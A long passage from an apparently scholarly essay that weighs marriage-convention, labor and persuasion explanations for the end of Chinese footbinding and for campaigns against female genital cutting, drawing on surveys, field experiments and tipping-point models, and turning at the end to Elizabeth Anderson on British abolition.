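Mackie shows this with a diagram, adapted from Schelling, that has curves but no numbers. Some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Let *x* be the share of families in a marriage market who choose natural feet, and suppose that the two choices pay as follows, in arbitrary units:

- Binding pays L = 2*x*.
- Natural feet pay R = −3 + 10*x*.

The payoffs from binding and from natural feet both rise with *x*. Binding gives a girl more of an advantage when fewer of her rivals have bound feet, and natural feet are worth more as more families accept them. The second effect is much stronger.

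When everyone binds, *x* is 0. Binding then has a payoff of 0, and a family that stops by itself gets −3, so nobody stops. If a group stops together, its members are as well off as before once −3 + 10*x* reaches 0, at *x* = 0.30. This is the critical mass, *k*. The tipping point, *t*, is where the two choices have the same payoff. Setting 2*x* equal to −3 + 10*x* gives *t* = 0.375, and above that share every family does better with natural feet.

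Suppose that 30 percent of families have pledged. They have lost nothing, but they are short of 37.5 percent, so the other families have no reason to join them. The members now start to teach their neighbors, who come to think worse of binding and better of natural feet, by one unit each:

- Binding now pays L′ = −1 + 2*x*.
- Natural feet now pay R′ = −2 + 10*x*.

The same two calculations give a new critical mass, *k*′, of 0.10 and a new tipping point, *t*′, of 0.125. The 30 percent who have already pledged are well above the tipping point, so the rest follow.

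| Share with natural feet (*x*) | Binding, before education | Natural feet, before education | Binding, after education | Natural feet, after education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | −1.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Neither method would have worked here by itself. The pledge alone stalls at 30 percent. Education alone makes everyone unhappier with binding, but a family that stops by itself still gets −2 instead of −1, so nobody's behavior changes. Mackie warns reformers to expect this. An education campaign may seem to achieve nothing until the moment the custom collapses, so he advises them to measure attitudes in the meantime. It would also explain why Chinese scholars could criticize footbinding throughout the nineteenth century without any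 visible result. (If education changes the payoffs enough, it can work alone, because even the first family to stop then comes out ahead.)

In the example, the temptation to break the pledge lasts until *t*, although Mackie writes that it disappears once the group reaches *k*. At 30 percent, before the education campaign, a member family gets 0 and could get 0.6 by quietly binding its daughter's feet. The marriage model therefore needs some honor to explain why members kept their word. Mackie notes that they had pledged in public, often in front of their church, and that a family that broke its promise would have been disgraced.

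The numbers are for a single marriage market, but real markets overlap. Once the families of one district had changed, they could be the first natural-footed families in the next district's market and help tip it too. Mackie wrote the article mainly to recommend the same method against female genital cutting in Africa.

### What the Tinghsien figures measure

Mackie bases his account of how fast footbinding collapsed on the sociologist Sidney Gamble's figures for Tinghsien. Mackie presents them as shares of the whole population in each year, but the years are almost certainly years of birth. A 1929 survey rules out Mackie's reading. Cartwright (2017) reports in *Foot-Binding* that the survey covered more than 500 Tinghsien families and found bound feet on nearly all the women over forty and about half of all females. The women over forty were born before 1889, the year for which Mackie gives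 99 percent.

This puts the collapse later. Mothers usually started binding when a girl was between six and eight, so girls born in 1899 faced it around 1906, more than thirty years after the first pledge society was founded, and 94 percent of them had their feet bound. Girls born in 1919 would have faced it around 1926, and none had their feet bound. The change still took about twenty years, but it happened after the societies' first campaigns, around the time of the 1912 ban and while factory cotton was spreading through the countryside.

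Many other places gave up footbinding even later. In all ten of the Sichuan counties that Melissa Brown and colleagues studied, at least 40 percent of the girls born between 1920 and 1924 had their feet bound at some point. In Luliang, in the southwestern province of Yunnan, the figure was over 80 percent for girls born in the early 1940s, and in a few Yunnan villages mothers were still binding their daughters' feet in the 1950s. China as a whole took about half a century to abandon the custom, though a single village might do so within a generation.

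### The case for work

Bossen and Gates argue that mothers bound their daughters' feet to keep them at work. A six-year-old girl doesn't want to sit and spin all day, but she will if walking hurts. Her work helped support the family as long as they could sell or barter homemade thread and cloth. Factory yarn and cloth then undercut the price of homemade goods, so mothers had less to gain from keeping girls seated, and they stopped binding.

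Melissa Brown and colleagues describe a Ms. Wang, born in Hubei province in 1926. Her mother died when she was six or seven, which left the household without its weaver. An uncle bound Wang's feet when she was about eight, several years younger than her elder sister had been, and she was soon spinning and weaving. One hemp grain bag she made sold for enough to buy ten days' rice for a family of eight. At eighty-three, she still resented that her relatives had kept her at home until she was twenty-four, six years past the usual age for marriage, and then married her into a household that owned neither land nor a house.

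Lin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, reports in a review of Bossen and Gates's book that footbinding declined at every site they studied as local textile mills grew or factory cloth was imported. One site was Ding county (formerly spelled Tinghsien). Historians know it for its experiments in mass education, but Bossen and Gates attribute the end of footbinding there to factory cloth too.

Melissa Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, used surveys of 7,683 women to test whether the work a woman did as a girl predicted whether she had ever had bound feet, accounting for her county, year of birth, and family's wealth and education. In Sichuan, girls who made goods for sale had odds of binding about 65 percent higher than otherwise similar girls. The estimate for the other provinces was about the same size but less certain, and it might be due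 to chance.

Some of their other results don't fit the theory well. They had figures for the daily output of 137 spinners, and the girls with bound feet spun about as much cotton as the others. So there is no sign that mothers got more thread by crippling their daughters, although binding may have made girls start younger or give less trouble. The figures also count against the old idea that binding made women idle. A girl's year of birth mattered a great deal too, even when her handwork did not differ. In Sichuan, the odds of binding fell by about 16 percent with each later year of birth. Something besides the kind of work girls did was changing. It could have been the price of thread, since the survey recorded only whether a girl had made goods, not what they were worth.

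Lin argues that Bossen and Gates show that binding declined along with handwork, but not that mothers had bound feet for the sake of handwork. Mothers may have bound their daughters' feet for marriage, as they said, and put the girls to work as well. Some girls had their feet bound at four, before they could do useful work, and others at fifteen, after years of it. Lin also points out that Bossen and Gates never test marriage as a rival cause, so they can't show which mattered more.

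The labor theory does fit the places that held out longest. The public radio station WUSF (2007) carried a report from a village where every family had bound its daughters' feet because the textile business made the village rich. The families continued long after the 1912 ban. One woman, then eighty-six, remembered her mother putting big shoes over her bandaged feet when the inspectors came. Melissa Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips similarly found in surveys that women who had heard of a ban as girls were as likely to have had bound feet as women who had not. Several women described taking off the bandages to avoid a fine and putting them back on afterward.

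Mackie saw some of this evidence before his article appeared, because Gates had sent him her early results. Almost none of the women she had interviewed remembered direct propaganda against footbinding, so she doubted that anti-footbinding societies did much to end it outside the cities and the elite. Mackie replied in a footnote that her findings complemented his, since families had openly weighed a daughter's marriage against the need for her labor, as his theory allows. He added that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite. He also noted Gates's own report that footbinding disappeared for good while other customs about women changed unevenly. People who have abandoned a convention have no reason to return to it, whereas an economic theory would predict some revival when conditions revert.

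Mackie also has a good answer to the broader claim that footbinding ended because modern life weakened the family. A survey of Chinese city dwellers found that parents had arranged 54 percent of marriages from 1900 to 1938, so the traditional family was still strong in the cities when footbinding ended there.

### Whether bound feet helped a girl marry

Melissa Brown and colleagues found that 99 percent of the women they surveyed had married, but that only 66 percent of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. In most regions, only about 35 percent of the women who had ever had bound feet still had them when they married, because the rest had let their feet out before the wedding. If footbinding was a convention of the marriage market, girls with natural feet should have had trouble finding husbands.

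China had a shortage of brides, so almost any woman could find a husband. The better question is whether bound feet helped her marry into a wealthier family. Melissa Brown and colleagues compared each woman's parents with her husband's family by whether they owned land, a house and a draft animal. About 31 percent of the women had married up, 22 percent had married down, and the rest had married at the same level. Bound feet made no significant difference in three of the four regions and gave a small advantage in the fourth, Sichuan. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) cites figures from Sichuan in which 34 percent of women who had had bound feet married up, compared with 30 percent of other women.

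These results refute the simple idea that a girl needed bound feet to marry. They are weaker evidence against Mackie's theory, because most of the women in the survey grew up while the custom was already failing. His model predicts that natural feet will carry no penalty once enough families have dropped the convention. To account for this, Melissa Brown and colleagues left out age groups in which fewer than half of the girls had had their feet bound, but that cutoff is too low. Where half of the girls have natural feet, the convention has already broken down or is about to. A fair test would need women from places where nearly every girl had bound feet, and few of them were still alive to interview.

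The convention also depends on what parents believed, whether or not they were right. More than a third of the women who gave a reason for binding mentioned marriage, and Melissa Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that mothers probably did think binding would get their daughters a better husband. Some people behaved as though they believed this, in ways that are hard to explain by the value of thread. In Fujian, women recalled brides wearing light bindings for the mother-in-law to see and removing them for good around the time of the wedding. A woman in Yunnan who had already unbound her feet bound them again when she learned that all the women in her future husband's family had bound feet.

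The belief that girls with natural feet wouldn't find husbands also outlived footbinding, which does pose a problem for Mackie's model. In that model, parents stop binding once they expect other families to accept natural feet. Yet many women who had unbound their feet remembered their mothers disapproving and warning them that they would never marry. Some mothers kept saying so after there was no spinning left to do. Either they didn't mean it, or they gave up binding while still expecting that natural feet would keep their daughters from marrying.

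The anthropologist John Shepherd explains footbinding by status, and some of the best evidence for his view comes from Taiwan. Cheng and colleagues report that he used the 1915 census to compare women of the island's majority group. Women who had never had bound feet first married at an average age of 20.4, compared with 18.6 for women who had. An earlier study found bound feet on 85 percent of daughters raised by their own parents but only 78 percent of adopted daughters, perhaps because families were less willing to go to the trouble for them. The average marriage ages alone don't show whether women with bound feet married younger because bound feet attracted offers sooner, or because poorer families bound fewer feet and kept their daughters at work for longer.

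### Taiwan

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895, and its officials counted women with bound feet in the censuses of 1905 and 1915. Cheng and colleagues use these records to separate a parent's decision to bind a girl's feet from a grown woman's decision to unbind her own. Most people in Taiwan were Hoklo, whose ancestors had come from Fujian. About 68 percent of Hoklo women had bound feet in 1905. The Hakka, about 13 percent of the population, had never taken up the custom, and fewer than 1 percent of Hakka women had bound feet.

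Taiwan's Japanese colonial government disliked footbinding but feared that a ban would cause a backlash. Instead it placed articles in newspapers and magazines, sent doctors and scholars to speak in schools, and sponsored natural-foot societies run by prominent Taiwanese. Parents seem to have responded to the campaign. Among women in their late twenties or older in 1905, who had passed the age for binding before the Japanese arrived, 75 to 80 percent had bound feet. The share was 67.9 percent for those aged 16 to 20 and 54.6 percent for girls aged 11 to 15.

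The campaign covered the whole island, so there is no unaffected group to compare, and some families may have wanted only to please their new rulers. But women's work had hardly changed yet, so this case is probably the best evidence that persuasion alone could reduce footbinding.

Few grown women responded to the campaign. By 1905 only 0.7 percent of the women who had ever had bound feet had unbound them, but ten years later 63.1 percent had. Cheng and colleagues argue that sugarcane gave women a good reason to unbind their feet, even though unbinding was painful, especially for older women, and restored only part of their strength and mobility.

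Under Japanese colonial rule, private companies from Japan built modern sugar refineries with government subsidies and guaranteed farmers a price for cane. The land planted with cane grew ninefold between 1903 and 1918. Cane required far more work from women than rice did. In a 1919 farm survey, a plot of rice took 94 days of men's labor and 16 days of women's, while the same area of cane took 138 days of men's labor and 79 days of women's. Women in cane-growing households spent 110 days a year on the crop, compared with 68 in rice-growing households, and cane farmers also hired more than twice as much female labor.

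Cheng and colleagues compared 197 townships and found more unbinding where cane had expanded more. That alone doesn't show that cane was the cause, because farmers chose their own crops, and a conservative man might refuse both to plant a new crop and to let his wife unbind her feet. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects unbinding only through how much cane people plant. They chose the narrow-gauge railroads that the sugar companies built to carry cane to the refineries. Ordinary railroads also bring trade, travelers and new ideas, which could affect unbinding in other ways, but these lines were unsafe for passengers and carried only cane.

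The economists first use the density of cane railroads in each township to predict how much its cane land grew. They then test whether this predicted growth is correlated with unbinding, ignoring the part of the growth that might reflect the farmers' own attitudes. By this estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of cane's share of the land, about 11 percentage points, raised the share of women who had unbound their feet by 18.9 points. It also lowered the share of Hoklo women who still had bound feet by 12.8 points.

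The true effect may well be smaller. The direct comparison without the railroads gives about 8 points, and the railroad method gives about 11 if townships are not weighted by population. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the railroad estimate is higher because it reflects farmers who switched crops when a line arrived, who were probably less attached to tradition than their neighbors. The railroad method is also imperfect because the map of the lines dates from 1919, four years after the census, and the companies had good reason to lay track where farmers already wanted to grow cane. Sugar is also unlikely to have been the only cause, since cane was concentrated in the southwest, while about 61 percent of the women in the average township had unbound their feet.

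The government outlawed the binding of young girls' feet in 1915, although grown women could keep theirs bound. By 1920 only 11 percent of Hoklo women had bound feet. Cheng and colleagues argue that the change was already well under way when the ban came. But the ban came in the same year as the second census, and there was no count between 1905 and 1915, so we can't tell how many of the women in the 63.1 percent had acted before it. The comparison between townships is more reliable, since the ban would distort it only if officials had enforced it more strictly in the sugar districts.

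### Hakka neighbors

Cheng and colleagues then looked for evidence about marriage. Hakka men did not look for brides with bound feet, and each year between 7 and 15 percent of them married Hoklo women. A Hoklo girl with many Hakka neighbors therefore had more possible husbands who didn't care about her feet. In 1905, 77.5 percent of Hoklo women had bound feet in prefectures where the Hakka were less than 1 percent of the population, compared with 34.6 percent in prefectures where the Hakka were more than 40 percent.

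The Hoklo might also have been copying their Hakka neighbors, with no thought of marriage. To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared the effect of the Hakka share of the population in a woman's own village with the effect of the Hakka share in neighboring villages. People copy the neighbors they see every day, so if imitation explained the pattern, the share in her own village should have mattered much more. Marriages, however, often crossed village lines. In one village in central Taiwan, both spouses came from the village in only 30 percent of couples. When the Hakka share in a woman's own village was 1 percentage point higher, the share of Hoklo women who had ever had bound feet was 0.11 points lower, compared with 0.09 points lower for the same difference in neighboring villages. The two effects were not statistically different, as one would expect if marriage was the reason.

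This is suggestive at best, because people also see the next village often, and Hoklo families with little attachment to the custom may have been the ones who settled among the Hakka. But Hoklo footbinding dropped sharply once the Hakka were about 6 percent of a village, rather than declining steadily as their share rose, and this fits Mackie's model very well. Without needing to be organized, the Hakka were doing what members of a pledge society promised to do, raising daughters with natural feet and sons who would marry such women.

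### What each account explains

The marriage account explains why parents who thought binding useless kept doing it, why a bride might bind her feet again for her mother-in-law, and why a few Hakka families made such a difference, but it explains less about timing. The labor account explains why binding lasted in villages that depended on making cloth by hand and why grown women in Taiwan took off their bandages when they did. It doesn't explain why Taiwanese parents were already binding fewer girls' feet before the sugar boom.

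The two explanations fit together better than the argument between Mackie and Gates suggests, because work affects the payoff of each choice. When factory thread made a daughter's seated work less valuable, the payoff from binding fell. When cane farmers wanted women who could walk, the payoff from natural feet rose. In the worked example, changing each payoff by one unit would have exactly the same effect as the education campaign, lowering the tipping point to 12.5 percent. If each changed by two units, the payoff when everyone else bound would be −2 for binding and −1 for natural feet, so each family would gain by stopping, even alone. Villages where work changed that much did not need a pledge society, and the women there would have had no propaganda to remember.

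If so, pledges and teaching mattered most where work had changed too little to end the custom by itself. That was probably the case among the educated, well-off families in the coastal cities, whom the societies were trying to reach. These families had the least need of their daughters' earnings and the most reason to care what foreigners thought, so Appiah's explanation is most plausible for them. But the evidence about them is also the weakest. Melissa Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips point out that factories and mills were opening in the same cities as footbinding ended, and that no survey recorded which city families had stopped or why. Nobody asked women about it systematically until the 1990s, when the last who remembered it were in the countryside.

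## Whether a campaign can end a custom by design: female genital cutting and group experiments

Mackie's 1996 article also recommended pledges against female genital cutting, which was still practiced in Africa. Researchers have since been able to study such a campaign while it was happening, whereas nobody can now interview the city families who joined the societies against footbinding.

Female genital cutting is any procedure that removes or injures part of a girl's external genitals for nonmedical reasons. In the most severe form, infibulation, the cutter removes tissue and sews up the wound, leaving only a small opening. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and fatal complications in childbirth. *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, by Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, cites figures from the mid-2010s showing that about 200 million girls and women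 were living with the consequences and three million more girls were at risk each year.

Mackie was a graduate student when he heard about infibulation in Somalia. According to UC San Diego Today's *It Takes a Village or 10*, it reminded him of footbinding because parents practiced both customs to make their daughters marriageable. In the summer of 1998 he learned that some villages in Senegal had already made the kind of pledge he recommended, though the reformers there had never heard of his article.

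### The village declarations in Senegal

The pledges grew out of classes run by Tostan, a Senegalese nongovernmental organization. *The TOSTAN Program Evaluation of a Community Based Education Program in Senegal* (Diop, Faye and colleagues, 2004) reports that Malicounda was the first village to declare publicly that it would stop cutting, in 1996 or 1997 (the evaluation is inconsistent about the year). In Kolda, a poor region where about 88 percent of women had been cut, 18 villages made a joint declaration in 1998. Another 105 followed in 1999, 108 in 2001 and about 300 in 2002.

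Tostan's classes met three times a week for six months and covered hygiene, problem solving, women's health and human rights. About 30 women and up to 10 men took part in each village, according to the Guttmacher Institute. Each participant passed the lessons on to a friend or relative. The class then held public meetings, and if the village supported ending cutting, its leaders visited other villages where people had family ties. Finally, the villages made a joint declaration at a festival. The method combined education with a pledge, as Mackie recommended, and applied both to villages whose children married one another. The head of a village that had not taken part told interviewers that if his village stopped cutting and the next one didn't, girls from his village might not find husbands there.

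In a non-randomized study, Diop and colleagues compared 20 villages where Tostan taught in 2001 with 20 similar villages where it did not. They interviewed people before the classes and again about two years later, and asked mothers which of their daughters had been cut.

| Women interviewed | Approved of cutting, before | Approved, two years later | Daughters aged 5–10 uncut, before | Uncut, two years later |
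|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the classes | 72% | 16% | 21% | 49% |
| Others in the same villages | 72% | 28% | 21% | 44% |
| Comparison villages | 89% | 60% | 20% | 21% |

The first two rows have the same starting figures because the evaluation gives a single baseline for the program villages. Approval also fell in the comparison villages, where people could hear Tostan's radio programs, but mothers there reported no less cutting. Mackie would expect this if families had come to dislike the custom but still found it too risky to abandon on their own.

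But the figures for daughters look too good. Cutting is permanent, and the girls who were seven to ten at the last interview had been five to eight at the first, when only about 21 percent of girls that age were uncut. The five- and six-year-olds had been three or four, and 68 percent of all girls under five were uncut then. Even if every family had stopped cutting on the day of the first interview, only about 37 percent of girls aged five to ten should have been uncut two years later. Chance, or changes in which women answered, could explain part of the gap between 37 percent and the reported 49 percent, but some mothers had probably stopped admitting that their daughters were cut.

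Families had a reason to hide cutting, because Senegal had outlawed it in 1999. One participant said that a whole family near Dabo had gone to prison and that people were frightened. The results therefore can't show what the declarations would have achieved without force. The figures for girls under five are at least arithmetically possible, and they suggest a smaller effect. The share of these girls who were uncut rose from 68 to 78 percent among daughters of women who took the classes, and from 77 to 81 percent in the comparison villages.

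The declaration may have convinced fewer people than its organizers hoped. Among women who had heard of the 2002 declaration, 26 percent of those who took the classes had attended it, compared with 7 percent of the others. About 69 percent of the women from the classes thought the cutting would now stop, but only 46 percent of the others did. The lower figure matters because, in Mackie's theory, a pledge spreads by changing the expectations of families who haven't made it.

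A later qualitative study, *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme*, found that many villagers stopped cutting after a declaration, though they had little support afterward. In 2021 Tostan and the research organization IDinsight considered a more rigorous experimental or quasi-experimental evaluation, but concluded that it would require changes to the program, according to Tostan's *Evaluations & Research*. Much of the case for the declarations still depends on what people told interviewers.

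### Looking for the tipping point in Sudan

Development agencies spent millions of dollars a year on programs based on the convention theory before anyone tested whether cutting behaved like a convention. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this with a simple version of Mackie's model in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, which *Science* published in revised form in 2015.

In a simple model, a successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, and cutting a daughter does harm *c*, which is less than *b*. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share *p* of families cut, a family can expect *pb* − *c* from cutting and (1 − *p*)*b* from not cutting. These are equal when *p* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). For example, if *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, *p* is 0.6. When more than 60 percent of families cut, the others do better by joining them.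 When fewer do, the families that still cut do better by stopping. The tipping point therefore comes when 40 percent have abandoned the practice.

The model predicts that a community can't stay split for long, so either nearly all of its families will cut their daughters or nearly none will. Both kinds of community may exist, with few in between.

To avoid relying on parents' word, the researchers looked for henna on girls' feet. Families in the Sudanese state of Gezira usually have a girl cut just before she starts primary school, or earlier. They put henna on her feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In the summer of 2013, photographers and doctors visited schools in 45 communities as about 2,300 girls enrolled. The photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and the doctors, who examine new pupils anyway, asked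 each girl whether she was "purified," the local word for cut, and when it had happened.

In one community every girl was cut. In the other 44, some girls were cut and others weren't, and when the researchers ranked the communities by cutting rate, the rates rose smoothly from lowest to highest. In Taiwan, Hoklo footbinding had dropped sharply once the Hakka reached a certain share of a village. The researchers found no such threshold in Gezira, where families who cut their daughters often lived next door to families who didn't.

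Defenders of the convention theory can answer that a village may contain more than one marriage market. If two groups in a village never intermarry, one could have a cutting norm and the other a noncutting norm, and the village would look mixed. Efferson and colleagues anticipated this reply and asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and some said no. The researchers also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, a computer task that measures how readily people connect cut or uncut girls with good or bad words. If two opposed norms had coexisted, the scores should have formed two clusters, but they formed one.

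Two other replies are harder to dismiss. The survey covered girls of about six, so it counted those who would be cut at seven or eight as uncut. A community where every family cuts its daughters could therefore look mixed if families did so at different ages. Some communities may also have been abandoning the custom at the time. But if so, dozens of them were at different stages in the same summer, which suggests a slow decline rather than the sudden collapse Mackie describes.

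Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that the study did not test interventions and so could not show that one worked better than another. The study is strong evidence against the idea that all the families in a village have the same tipping point. It doesn't show that families ignore one another, and the researchers say that some families in every community cared about marriageability.

### How differences between families can stall a campaign

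In a later article, *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr examined what happens when everyone wants to conform but some families like the custom more than others. Each family then has its own threshold, the share of other families who must stop before it will stop too. If a share *q* of families have stopped, the share who have stopped in the next period is F(*q*), the share of families whose threshold is *q* or lower. Depending on how the thresholds are distributed, there may be no tipping point.

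In a hypothetical village of 100 families, every family cuts its daughters. Thirty families will stop once 20 percent of the village has stopped, another 30 will stop at 45 percent, and the last 40 will stop at 70 percent. A campaign can persuade 30 families to stop regardless of what the others do.

| Families the campaign persuades | Stopped at first | Next round | Round after | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
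| The 30 most willing | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A cross-section (9, 9 and 12 from the three groups) | 30 | 51 | 72 | 100 |
| 30 of the 40 most reluctant | 30 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

When a campaign recruits the most willing families, it gains people who would have followed others anyway, and the next group still won't stop until 45 percent have. Yet willing families are the easiest to bring to a meeting or a festival. In a University of Zurich news release, Vogt warned that a public declaration might attract only families who were already inclined to stop and have little effect on everyone else.

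Recruiting the reluctant is hard because they are the least likely to listen. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, people's initial preferences also mattered much more than who was recruited. Almost nobody followed the recruits if most families were strongly attached to cutting, while many did if most were nearly ready to stop. The choice of recruits made a large difference only in populations between these extremes.

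Evidence from other places also suggests that some communities have tipping points and others do not. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reviews a study by Novak, who estimated the spread of thresholds in communities across Burkina Faso and found both kinds of community. In Colby News' *Beyond the Tipping Point*, Novak gives the example of one household that would stop cutting once half the community had and another that would wait for 70 percent. In rural Bangladesh, a program against child marriage called the Tipping Point Initiative had no significant average effect on behavior in a randomized trial covering 51 communities.

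### Changing what families want

If thresholds depend on how much people value the custom, a campaign could try to lower them by persuasion. In *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016) tried this by making four versions of a 90-minute family drama set in rural Sudan. Three versions include about 27 minutes of relatives arguing over whether to have their daughters cut. One deals with health, religion and purity, one with marriage prospects, and one with both. The fourth version leaves cutting out. None of the three portrays the relatives who favor cutting as villains. In each of them, the family finally approaches the grandfather, who agrees to give up cutting and compares it to facial scarring, an old custom that was already disappearing.

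In the first experiment, 189 people watched a film and took the implicit association test immediately afterward. Between 67 and 73 percent of those who saw a film about cutting had positive associations with uncut girls, compared with 36 percent of those who saw the version that left cutting out. The second experiment tested 7,729 people in 122 communities about a week after the screening. Only the film that covered both subjects still had a clear effect, a small one of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The people who had started out most negative about uncut girls did not change. Vogt and colleagues measured only attitudes, so the films may not have prevented any cutting.

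Two studies that La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe did measure cutting. From 1994 to 2003, Egypt's health ministry ran a radio campaign about the dangers of cutting. Khalifa compared villages with better and worse reception and found that women exposed to the campaign as girls were 13 percent less likely to be cut, and that their families received a 25 percent lower bride price. This supports part of Mackie's theory, since parents who gave up the custom while their neighbors kept it seem to have hurt their daughters' marriage prospects.

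The other study is a trial in Sierra Leone, where cutting is part of Bondo, the ceremony that brings a girl into the women's secret society. Corno and La Ferrara tested two programs. In one, villagers discussed the effects of cutting on health and education. In the other, they chose a different sign to replace the cut and kept the rest of the ceremony. Three years later, each program had lowered a girl's chance of being cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 23 percent. The effect was substantial, but most of the cutting continued, so neither program caused the custom to collapse.

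### When people misjudge their neighbors

A campaign is much easier if most people already agree with it but don't know that most others do too. This mistake is called pluralistic ignorance, and the Oregon landlords made it about one another. Correcting it requires only accurate information.

In a field experiment in Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn and colleagues asked married men whether women should be free to work outside the home. More than 80 percent said yes, but more than 90 percent of the men underestimated how many others would. The researchers then told some of them the true figure. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that these men were substantially more willing to give up cash to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In later surveys in 60 countries, Bursztyn and colleagues found that people in nearly all the developing countries also underestimated support for women's freedom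 to work.

The information helped because it was good news for the reform. If only 20 percent of the men had favored women's work, telling them so would probably have strengthened the norm. Good news can also discourage people. When Cantoni and colleagues told people in Hong Kong that more of their fellow citizens planned to join a protest than they had expected, they became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought they were not needed.

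Ferreira and colleagues combined information with a public commitment in an experiment in Somalia, where many people misjudged how much support remained for infibulation, known there as Pharaonic circumcision. At village meetings, a facilitator drew a circle on the ground and asked everyone who wanted to abandon the practice to step inside. Where people had expected a fair amount of support for abandoning it, many stepped in and cutting declined. Where they had expected little, few stepped in and cutting did not decline. In some meetings, the facilitator first announced what share of people had privately favored abandonment. This combination reduced cutting only where the announced share was larger than the share who then stepped into the circle.

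So villagers could privately agree with a reform even if few of them supported it in public. The circle let willing families find one another, which is what Mackie wants a pledge to do, but it also showed everyone who had stayed outside.

### A quarter of the group

The most direct evidence that a small group can overturn a convention comes from an online game. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, players met in random pairs and each typed a name for the person pictured. They earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though their total could not fall below zero (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social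 convention*). Each group soon settled on one name.

Then the researchers' confederates, whom the other players could not identify, all began typing a different name and typed only that name from then on. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the players. All five attempts failed, and by the last round an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the ordinary players in each group switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

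Centola and colleagues explain this by players' memory. In their model, a player types whichever name came up most often in about the last 12 encounters. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a player will see it about three times in 12, but occasionally, by chance, often enough to switch. Each person who switches makes others slightly more likely to switch. When there are too few confederates, those who switched return to the old name before others join them. In the model, the threshold is about 24 percent in large groups, and it rises with the length of people's memories. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to apply to every convention.

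A name is much easier to change than a moral practice. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and nobody's religion or family history depended on it. They played about 45 rounds on average after the confederates began, learned the result of each choice at once, and could correct a mistake in the next round at a cost of 10 cents. A mother in Gezira decides once for each daughter, can't undo the cut, and may wait ten years to see whether staying uncut affects a girl's marriage. She can also ask who is behind a campaign and what they want.

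In simulations, Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority could still overturn the old convention when everyone preferred it twice as much as the new one, though the minority had to be somewhat larger. If everyone preferred the new one by the same margin, a minority of less than 10 percent was enough. That fits Mackie's advice to educate people before asking them to pledge. But the simulated players all had the same preference, whereas families disagree about cutting, which makes the custom hard to tip. The experiment also shows that a hidden group can replace one convention with another that is no better by making the new one look more popular than it is.

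### When a planned campaign should work

A custom is likely to tip only if most people care more about doing what others do than about the custom itself. Campaigners can check this beforehand by asking families privately whether they approve of the custom and what they would do if half their neighbors stopped. If many would carry on, the campaign has to persuade people one by one or change what they gain from the custom, as sugarcane did in Taiwan. It may still do a lot of good, like the programs in Sierra Leone, but each success will take about as much work as the last.

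If families do base their choices on what other families do, the campaign has to reach those other families too, which for a marriage custom means the villages where their children marry. It should recruit some reluctant families along with the willing ones. The organizers can also use the private survey to decide whether to hold a public declaration. If support for ending cutting is higher than people think, they can announce the figure and then invite families to commit themselves. They would do better to wait if support is low, because a declaration would mostly reveal how few families have stopped. Afterward, families who pledged need to be able to see that others are keeping their word, because a family that suspects its neighbors of cutting in secret has reason to do the same.

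Campaigners also need to know what form the custom might settle into next. In the 1990s Somali families began to abandon infibulation for a less severe form of cutting called Sunna, which most of them now practice. Gulesci and colleagues (2025), whose work La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott review, tested in three ways whether this shift was a step toward ending cutting altogether. Each test suggested that without some further change Somalia will stay with Sunna.

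## Argument and social movements: the British campaign against slavery

Many parents who imposed footbinding and cutting on their daughters would have been glad to stop if other families had stopped too. Slaveholders, by contrast, profited from slavery whatever their neighbors did, so a pledge or an accurate survey of local opinion would have given them little reason to free anyone. Yet Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833, after a campaign that many scholars call the first modern social movement. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses this history to argue that people do not discover that a practice is wrong just by thinking hard about it.

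### Anderson's theory

Anderson explains her reasoning in a podcast interview, Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*. It has five steps:

1. Moral rules are rules that people could all agree to live under. Whether they could is partly a question of fact, so nobody can settle it from an armchair.
2. People with unchecked power over others come to confuse what they want with what is right.
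3. Argument alone rarely corrects this bias, because the powerful rely on the same biased judgment to decide how a principle applies.
4. Contention can correct it. This is Anderson's word for complaining about a rule, demanding that it change and interfering with its normal operation, as people do in strikes, boycotts and escapes. The people whom the rule hurts have to take part.
5. After a society adopts a new rule, it can learn from living under it. This is an experiment in living.

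The Golden Rule illustrates the problem in step 3. Slaveholders and abolitionists both accepted it but still disagreed about slavery. A slaveholder could say that in a slave's place he would want a kind master.

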